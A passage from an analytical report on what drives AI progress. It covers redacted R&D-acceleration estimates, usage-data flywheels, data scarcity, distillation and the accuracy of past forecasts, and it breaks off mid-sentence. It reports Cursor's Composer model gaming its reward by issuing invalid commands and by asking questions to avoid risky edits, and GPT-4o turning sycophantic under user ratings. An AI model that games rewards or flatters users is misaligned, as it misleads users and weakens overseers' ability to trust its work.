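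Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, says the redactions also cover METR's reasons for crediting AI. So readers can check the acceleration, at least roughly, against public scores, but they have to take the 80% on trust. Halfway through the visit, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities.

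Anthropic has previously told the public something different from what it told evaluators. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated that one indicator in it implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

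### What would separate the causes

A developer could separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods by training four models, one for each combination of last year's or this year's methods with last year's or this year's compute. If the new methods help much more at the larger scale, the extra gain is the part of algorithmic progress that depends on bigger training runs. Testing this at the frontier would be expensive, but companies already train series of smaller models to plan their large ones. Publishing those results for old and new methods would answer much of the question.

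Measuring how much AI speeds up research requires an experiment with people. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as the Opus group did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot had no group working without AI, and it tested one well-defined programming task, which is a small part of research. To test Tadepalli's argument, a larger trial would also have to vary how much computing power each participant could use for experiments.

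Regular figures on research computing would also help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company allocates its computing and how much of its research AI performs. If computing for experiments has grown much faster since October 2025 than before, Tadepalli is probably right about a large part of the acceleration. METR's attribution to AI looks much stronger if that computing grew at its old rate.

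The expected slowdown in spending will also test whether progress in methods depends on compute. If growth in compute falls to twofold a year and methods are unaffected, the best score on the ECI, which has been rising by 14 points a year, should rise by about 10.6 points a year. If methods slow in proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues predict, it should rise by about 6.5. After two years the predictions would be about 8 points apart, enough to distinguish them despite the usual scatter in individual models' scores. But if AI's contribution to research keeps growing, it could offset a real slowdown caused by compute and make it look as though compute had never mattered much.

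## How use produces training data, and what that data is worth

A company with a popular AI product has *usage data*, which are records of what people asked for, how they rated the answers, what they corrected and whether they kept the output. Rivals can't easily buy these records. The *data flywheel* is the proposed loop in which use yields data, data improves the model, and a better model attracts more use. A strong flywheel would support the trajectory argument, because AI would keep improving to some extent even if spending slowed. It would also mean that the most popular product tends to become the best one. The loop does exist, but the makers of one coding tool have published measurements that show modest gains.

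### From a prompt to a new model

When someone asks a chatbot to repair a spreadsheet formula, the developer's servers store the prompt and the answer. Agents generate more data. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists the model's reasoning steps, screen captures from a remote browser and information from connected apps among the data Google collects.

The user's reaction comes next. Few people press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, so the developer usually has to guess from what they do, such as copying the formula, asking the same question again or leaving. The guess can be crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of one company's loop, in which a plug-in for a code editor reports a suggestion as accepted if the programmer presses the Tab key, and as rejected if ten seconds pass or the programmer edits something else. A good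 suggestion that takes eleven seconds to read is therefore reported as rejected.

The developer then filters the records, removing duplicates, personal details and data from users who opted out. It can use the remaining records as examples, rewards or tests. Google's reviewers judge whether an answer was poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one, which gives the model an example to imitate. A rating can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. A request that the model handled badly can join the tests that the next version has to pass. Finally, the developer retrains the model, checks that nothing important got worse, and releases it. Users then start producing records of the new model's behaviour.

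Most of the value is in the user's reaction to the answer. The model wrote the answer, so training on it without a rating teaches the model little new. The prompt shows what people want help with, but not what a good answer would have been.

### Whose data developers may use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all treat personal accounts differently from business customers. The table gives their default terms in 2026. (An API is the connection through which other companies' software sends requests to a model.)

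| Company | Personal accounts | Business accounts and API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | OpenAI may train on chats unless the user opts out | No training unless the organisation opts in |
| Anthropic | Anthropic may train on chats if the user's setting allows it | Outside the consumer terms that permit training |
| Google | Google trains on chats while "Keep Activity" is on, the default for adults | No training without the customer's permission (Google Workspace) |

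OpenAI's rules have changed little. TechRadar's *Your ChatGPT data automatically trains its AI models* described the same default in early 2025, for both free users and ChatGPT Plus subscribers. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, adds that the company reduces the amount of personal information in the data before training on it. The data can include images and files as well as text.

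Until Anthropic changed its policy in August 2025, it trained on consumer chats only if the user had switched the option on, according to Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to decide whether to allow training, and required them to choose if they wanted to keep using Claude after that. If a user agrees, Anthropic keeps their chats for five years instead of 30 days. The terms also cover programming sessions in Claude Code on personal accounts. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* left users' control over training in place.

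A paid plan doesn't exempt a personal Gemini account from training. *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), a check of Google's help pages in November, found no distinction between paid and free plans. *Google to stop blocking search history* (Smalley, 2026) reported that Google emailed users over the summer to say it would also start training on their search history and their use of services such as Maps, Shopping and Translate. Anyone who refused had to give up their saved search history. After protests, Google announced on 30 November that it would separate the two choices. Few companies know as much about what people search for, but a search log only records which link someone clicked and doesn't show how to write a good answer.

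Developers lose some of the best training data by excluding business customers. A lawyer's corrections to a model's draft contract would be useful, but under the default terms nobody may train a general model on them. Google doesn't train the models behind its Workspace AI services on the ratings that business users volunteer. The company that makes the application is often better placed to collect such data than the one that makes the model, because it sees what the customer did with the output. Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, is the best-documented case.

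### Cursor's loop

Cursor's Tab feature predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trained it in 2025 on which suggestions people accepted. Tab was then handling more than 400 million requests a day.

Cursor wanted the model to stay silent when it was likely to be wrong. In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

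0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A model that maximises reward will therefore make only suggestions that have at least a 25% chance of success. Cursor can make the model bolder or more cautious by changing the two numbers. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion.

To turn rewards into changes in the weights, Cursor used the policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning:

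direction of change = average of [reward × ∇ log π(a | s)].

Here s is the state of the code, a is what the model did, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model would do it. ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. The update makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely. But the average must be taken over the current model's actions. After each update, the existing records come from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new one and collect fresh reactions. One round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Most developers release a new model every few months, so they can't use this method on live data without rebuilding their release process.

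The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two shows what had improved:

0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01.

Programmers accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before. If they used to accept 25 out of every 100, for example, they now accepted about 25 out of 79, and the number of rejected suggestions fell from 75 to 54. That helps programmers concentrate, but by this count the model had mostly learned to withhold suggestions they would have rejected. The count misses any gain from longer accepted suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for a new model in its rival product, Copilot, and 20% more characters that programmers accepted and kept. The second measure is better because a model can't raise it just by making fewer suggestions.

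In 2026 Cursor applied the approach to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text, each about 0.8 of an English word) from interactions, turns them into rewards, updates the weights, tests the result and releases it. In trials on live users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

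Composer also found ways to collect reward without doing better work. At first, Cursor threw out records in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with on live users than in a simulation, because people who want their work done will complain. Still, Cursor caught the second trick through monitoring, without which the model would have edited less and less.

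Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, also depended on much besides its users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the improvement to more training, more complex simulated tasks and new learning methods. The model was built on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Chowdhry's *Cursor* (2026). It came close to the best models on Cursor's own benchmark, scoring 63.2% against 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports. Cursor has one of the fastest feedback loops in the industry, but it evidently didn't expect that loop to be enough for a bigger improvement. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents* describes a much larger model that the company was training from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the compute.

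### Ratings that rewarded flattery

OpenAI's update of GPT-4o shows the risk of trusting users' reactions too much. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces GPT‑4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked good separately. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

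The checks before release failed for a related reason. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the users' response. The trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it relied on much the same preferences as the reward that had helped cause it.

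A larger number of ratings would not have helped. If ratings differ from an answer's true quality by a systematic bias as well as by random noise, the expected squared error of an average of n ratings is

bias² + variance / n.

Suppose that single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 and that people rate agreeable answers 0.1 too high. With 100 ratings, the typical random error in their average is 0.05. With a million it is 0.0005, but the bias is still 0.1, so the extra ratings only make the developer more certain of an estimate that is 0.1 too high. To remove the bias, the developer needs some other kind of evidence, such as expert judgement or a later check of whether the advice worked.

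### What a larger user base adds

Even unbiased data adds less value as it accumulates. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, studied Amazon's weekly forecasts of product demand. The forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew, though by less and less. Adding products to the same category made almost no difference. Amazon's forecasts also improved over time for reasons that neither kind of data explained, and Bajari and colleagues suspected that better models and technology were responsible.

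The same pattern probably holds for many common uses of AI. A developer that has seen ten million requests for a cover letter will learn little from the next ten million. Statistics also limit the gain. To detect whether a new version changes a success rate p by an amount δ, a developer needs roughly

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

records for each version. If programmers keep 80% of a model's edits, detecting a relative gain of 2.28%, the size of Cursor's, takes about 7,700 edits per version. A gain one-tenth as large takes 770,000. So a company with ten times as many users as its rival can detect improvements about three times smaller, which is an advantage, but a slight one when both companies have millions of users.

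Rare requests are an exception. A company with a billion users will see many unusual problems that a company with ten million sees once or never, and products are often unreliable because they fail on unusual problems. Usage data also goes out of date when people start asking for different things, and a company with many users can replace it quickly.

*When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) finds that learning from customers protects a company against competitors when the data adds a lot to the product's value, keeps adding value as it accumulates, stays relevant, and leads to improvements that rivals can't copy. A smart thermostat fails the second condition because it needs only a few days to learn a household's habits. The paper also distinguishes learning that helps only the customer who supplied the data from learning that helps everyone. A chatbot that remembers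 someone's preferences gives that person a reason to stay, but those preferences improve the next model only if the developer can learn something general from them.

If the flywheel were the main cause of progress, the company with the most users should have the best model, and its lead should grow. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in September. In October, PPC Land reported that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Anthropic has far fewer consumer users, yet its Claude Fable 5.2 is roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index and ahead of it on Epoch's own work. Anthropic used to lag on the index and caught up while OpenAI had far more users to learn from.

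This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of user data. OpenAI might have fallen further behind without its users' data, and the companies differ in methods and computing power, among other things. The index also consists largely of tasks with definite answers, whereas ratings from chats mostly teach a model about tone and helpfulness. The number of users is also a poor measure of useful feedback. A programmer who works with an agent for an afternoon, runs the code and reports what broke may supply more useful feedback than hundreds of people who ask for recipes. But the comparison does rule out a flywheel so strong that popularity alone decides which model is best.

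### The stock of public text

Pre-training still depends mostly on text that people wrote for other reasons, and the supply is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates its size from Google's index, which holds about 250 billion web pages with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At about four bytes per token, that comes to about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's median estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion.

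Only 10–40% of this text is good enough to train on, but a developer can use it more than once. If a fifth of it is usable and repetition triples its value, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, which matches their published estimate. Their 90% interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to reach the limit between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, because the largest training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year.

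Villalobos and colleagues had made a similar forecast in 2022, wrongly expecting good text to run out by 2024. Like many predicted limits on AI, this one moved when people worked on it. Researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than books and papers, which made the estimated stock five times larger. They also found that models could train on the same text several times, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five.

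Training sets may also have grown more slowly than expected, at least where developers publish the figures. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and growth of 2.4-fold a year would have taken that to 86 trillion by 2026. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it pre-trained its model on just over 32 trillion. The leading American companies don't publish their figures and may use much more. A 32-trillion-token training set would reach 300 trillion in 2.6 years if it grew 2.4-fold a year, and in about six years at the rate implied by Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V4.

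Developers can stretch the text they have. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), going over the same text up to four times costs almost nothing in quality, after which new text is worth much more. The experiments in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) went further by training several models on the same text, with strong safeguards against memorising it, and combining their predictions. This matched an ordinary method that had 5.17 times as much data. The experiments used only 200 million tokens, or one 160,000th of DeepSeek's total, though the fitted trend suggests that the saving persists at larger sizes. Even so, exponential growth would soon use it up:

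ln 5.17 / ln 2.4 ≈ 1.9 years.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text, which would postpone the shortage by a similar amount of time, about a year and a half. They doubted that developers would get much of it, because training on private messages would violate people's privacy and competing companies own the data.

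Whether the shortage matters is still in dispute. Elon Musk has said that AI has already exhausted human data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has spoken of "peak data"; OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disagrees with both. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* reads Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* as a warning that AI may be approaching a ceiling, while BestHub's *2026 AI Index* concludes from the same report that no shortage is imminent. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that progress would not stop at once if text ran out, because training ever larger models on a fixed stock of text could deliver gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off.

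### Buying data and generating it

Paying people to write enough text for pre-training would be prohibitively expensive. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. But small amounts of carefully made data can be worth buying. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank outputs. The training sets contained only tens of thousands of prompts, yet people preferred the resulting model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size. Many of the prompts came from customers, so the training combined usage data with paid human judgement.

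Developers now also buy harder problems from specialists, and models can practise on those with checkable answers without any customers. Such tasks have probably contributed more than chat logs to recent progress in mathematics and programming. Jackson and colleagues make the same point about their own field. Simulated programming tasks work very well because a simulated computer is an accurate substitute for a real one. The person who gives the instructions is much harder to simulate, and Cursor's live loop is mainly useful for learning about that person.

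Model-written text is plentiful, but its value as training data is more doubtful when nothing checks it. OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, a rate of 36.5 trillion a year. But Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that models deteriorate if each generation trains on the previous one's output. Rare material disappears first, and eventually the text stops making sense. In one example, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits by the ninth generation.

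A bell curve shows how small losses can build up. Take 100 random draws from the curve, estimate its variance as their average squared distance from their own mean, draw the next 100 from the estimated curve, and repeat. On average each round loses 1% of the variance, because the draws lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one. After 100 rounds the expected variance is

(1 − 1/100)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

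of the original. Each generation inherits the losses of all the earlier ones.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data in every generation with adding new model-written data to what was already there. In a simple linear model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so the ninth has nine times the error of the first. If the data accumulates, the error is at most

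1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

times the first generation's, however many generations follow. Their experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same contrast.

The second setting is closer to practice because the text people wrote before 2022 still exists, so collapse is unlikely for a developer who keeps good archives. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that a model's own text need not do harm, but this doesn't mean that it helps. New information has to come from another source, such as a proof checker that rejects wrong answers or a user who reports that the code crashed. BestHub's summary of the AI Index similarly reports that model-written text can't yet replace real text in pre-training, but that mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster.

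### What rivals can copy, and what users stop posting

A data advantage is worth less if competitors can copy what it produces. They can do this through distillation, which means training their own model on a rival model's answers. In 2023 a team at Stanford made Alpaca by training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples that it had generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. Alpaca sounded much like the OpenAI model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) tested such imitations more carefully and found that they had copied ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge or skill, except on tasks that the copied answers covered well.

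Distillation works much better when the copied answers include the reasoning behind them. DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples selected with the help of its reasoning model R1. One of them, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead scored 47%. DeepSeek was copying its own model, and companies that want to prevent others from copying theirs can hide the models' reasoning or block suspicious accounts. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters in November that distillation was one of several reasons why Chinese models had narrowed the gap. However much distillation contributed, anyone who can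 query a model can gain part of the lead that its developer got from usage data.

Use of AI can also reduce the supply of new public data. Before ChatGPT, programmers often posted problems on the website Stack Overflow, where strangers would publicly answer them, vote on the answers and correct them. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated that activity on the site fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less helpful at the time. High- and low-quality posts declined similarly, so people weren't just taking their easy questions elsewhere.

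Those programmers still have questions, but a private company now holds the record. This strengthens the flywheel for that company, because its rivals can no longer read the exchange. But the record is also worse, because it contains a model's answer instead of one from an expert who would have explained why the obvious solution fails. Some of that knowledge is recovered if the programmer returns to say that the fix didn't work, but it is lost if the programmer works it out alone. The problem is greatest for new software, which older public text doesn't cover.

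### Learning from the results of actions

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, make the strongest claim for data from use. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can't take AI far beyond what people already know, and that developers have nearly used up the best human data. They expect experience, meaning what happens after an AI system acts, to become the main source of training data and eventually to dwarf what people have written.

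They expect future agents to differ from chatbots in several ways. An agent would operate in one continuous stream of events for months or years, instead of starting afresh in each conversation. It would act through software and instruments as well as words. Its rewards would come from measurable results, such as a patient's resting heart rate or a student's exam marks, rather than someone's opinion of whether an action looks sensible. It might also come to reason in ways unlike human thought. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

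AlphaProof and the mathematical results of 2026 are good evidence that learning from consequences works when a computer can check the consequence in seconds. They are much weaker evidence for areas such as business strategy, where results come slowly and may have causes other than the AI's actions. Rewarding an agent for measurable results also encourages tricks like the one Composer found. For example, an agent rewarded for lowering a patient's resting heart rate might recommend drugs that do so without making the patient healthier. Silver and Sutton propose letting the user adjust which measurements count. That would catch some tricks, but it makes the reward depend on human opinion again, which brings back the problem OpenAI had with GPT-4o. Villalobos and colleagues support the more basic point that AI will probably have to learn from the world at some stage to know more about it than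 people do.

Silver and Sutton's claim would look much stronger if an agent kept getting better at an ordinary job over several months, an ability Patel found missing. The agent should be compared with a copy that stopped learning on the first day but had the same software and computing power. The work should also lack an automatic checker, because agents have already succeeded with such checkers in mathematics and programming. A further test should measure whether the agent also improved at tasks outside the job, because a general model gains little from an agent that has only memorised one office's habits.

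Cursor, or any company with a similar loop, could run a smaller version now. It could give half of its users a model that learns from live reactions and the other half the same model without that stage, keeping all other updates identical. The published gains of 2–3% don't show whether the benefit keeps growing. If the gap between the groups were still widening after six months, the flywheel would be a continuing source of progress, and forecasts should include it. If the gap stopped at a few per cent, live feedback would be useful mainly for refining products, and most further progress would have to come from compute, better methods and tasks that developers build themselves.

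## How past forecasts of each kind turned out

Over the past decade, people who expected AI to stay near its current level have mostly underestimated its progress on tests with definite answers. People who extended trends have done better on those tests, but have often expected machines to do whole jobs years too soon. Almost all forecasters consider both the latest results and how fast they are changing, so few forecasts are purely of one kind, and the forecasters' reasons are often as useful as their numbers.

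### Benchmarks that moved early

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, offered prizes for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. Professional forecasters took part through the Hypermind platform. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares their first predictions with the results.

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
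| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Naming actions in videos | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising pictures altered to fool the model | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters had considered the MATH and MMLU results extremely unlikely. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express, but that doesn't fully explain their error. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast. Samotsvety worked without that limit, yet it gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50% by 2026.

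The MATH result came from a single Google model, Minerva, on the day the forecasts fell due. The previous record was about 7%, according to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), so the forecasts would have looked too optimistic a day earlier. Extending a trend would not have helped either. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who built the benchmark, used the trend in accuracy with model size to calculate that a model would need about 10³⁵ weights to reach 40%. Minerva passed 40% with 5.4 × 10¹¹ weights, because Google had trained it on more mathematical text and chosen its final answers by majority vote among many worked solutions.

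Steinhardt made his own forecasts in July 2022, after Minerva's release. The June 2023 scores, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, were well within the range he expected. The Hypermind forecasters' predictions for MMLU were again far too low.

The 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included specialists and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records at forecasting in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

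| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would give the chance of all four happening. The specialists' figure is about 65 times the superforecasters'. But all four results came from better language models, so together they are closer to one surprise than four.

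The participants were not cautious about technology in general. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 60 times the actual amount.

Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or about unlikely events that never happened, which suits both rules. The result is a good reason to compare any forecaster with a simple rule, but it doesn't show which rule works better for AI.

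### A good year for forecasters

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* allows that comparison by scoring the survey forecasts of 421 people, most of them early in AI careers. Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. The starting scores below include o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
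| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

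On the four benchmarks, the median forecast missed by 10 percentage points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 30. This is the clearest case in which expecting rapid improvement was more accurate than relying on present scores.

Among forecasters who explained their reasoning, those whose Cybench forecasts were too low often pointed to the difficulty of its tasks and didn't extend the trend in scores. Some whose SWE-bench Verified forecasts were too high argued that scores rise fastest in the middle of an S-curve, and so expected the benchmark to be nearly solved within the year. Many assumed revenue would keep growing two- or threefold a year, but it grew almost fivefold. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate overall than people who expected them later, so a good record on one-year questions is little help in choosing between their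 longer forecasts.

### What researchers expected

Surveys of AI researchers ask mostly about events that are still in the future. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. A 2016 survey had given 2061 for machines that outperform people at every task, so that median had barely changed before. ChatGPT came out between the two later surveys, so researchers probably moved their dates because of what they had just seen AI do.

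It is too early to check either date, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Different wording can move the median by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the whole shift. The 2023 respondents also expected the automation of all labour to come 69 years after machines can do every task better than people, a gap that is hard to explain by slow adoption alone.

The 2016 survey also asked about narrower tasks, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. Respondents expected a computer to need about 34 years to beat the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. Nine years after the survey, DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human scored 90. Respondents also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could do so by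 then.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The panel's main advantage over the older surveys is that its forecasts are specific enough to score. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts for 2030 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60%.

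### Two jumps

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with access to tools. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which measures performance on paid freelance projects, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026.

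The exam's 8% was low partly because Phan and colleagues had rejected questions that the leading models of the time could answer. They knew later models were likely to improve quickly, and wrote that models might plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. In July 2025, xAI reported that a version of Grok 4 scored 50.7% on the text questions alone, using tools. The low starting score on the freelance projects is harder to attribute to selection, because the projects came from work that people had been paid to do.

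### Chess within ten years

In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, made four predictions for the next ten years.

| Prediction for about 1968 | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| A computer will be world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program settled an algebra problem, the Robbins conjecture, in 1996; AI proved far more important results in 2026 |
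| A computer will write music that critics value | Critics have never agreed on a date |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs | This did not happen |

In 1965 Simon added that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Simon and Newell made an early trajectory argument. Their program, the Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the foundations of mathematics. They expected machines' abilities to increase rapidly until they covered everything the human mind had been applied to. But they had only a few years of results and no measured rate of improvement. Computers did go on to master chess and prove theorems, as they predicted, but chess took about thirty years longer than they expected. Investors or governments acting on their dates would have lost nearly all the money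 they put in before the predictions came true.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a more useful comparison for today's forecasts because their developers had plenty of money and growing amounts of data from cars on the road. By 2022 the industry had spent about $100 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere*. In 2016 Tesla was already collecting data from more than 3 million miles of its customers' driving every day. Companies and their leaders promised a great deal.

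| Date | Who | Promise | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's project | His team would try to ensure that his 11-year-old son never needed a licence at 16 | In late 2019 only a few invited passengers near Phoenix could ride without a driver |
| August 2016 | Ford | Cars without a steering wheel or pedals in a ride service by 2021 | Ford gave up on the project in 2022 |
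| September 2016 | John Zimmer, co-founder of Lyft | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Almost all Lyft rides in 2021 had human drivers |
| March 2018 | Waymo, formerly Google's project | Up to 20,000 new cars, enough for a million trips a day, in the early 2020s | About half a million rides a week in November 2026 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, head of Tesla | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020 |

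Waymo now runs a real transport service, though at about a fourteenth of the scale it described in 2018. It found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). But on 11 November California barred the cars from freeways, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

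The cars did improve quickly, so simply denying the trend would have been a mistake. California makes companies report how often a test car has to stop driving itself, or its driver takes over. Google's cars went about 1,250 miles between such events in 2015, 5,100 in 2016 and 30,000 in 2020. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2016 thought that cars would be ready once these events were as rare as crashes that American drivers report to the police, about one every 500,000 miles. That required roughly another hundredfold improvement. At the fourfold yearly rate of 2015–2016, it would take

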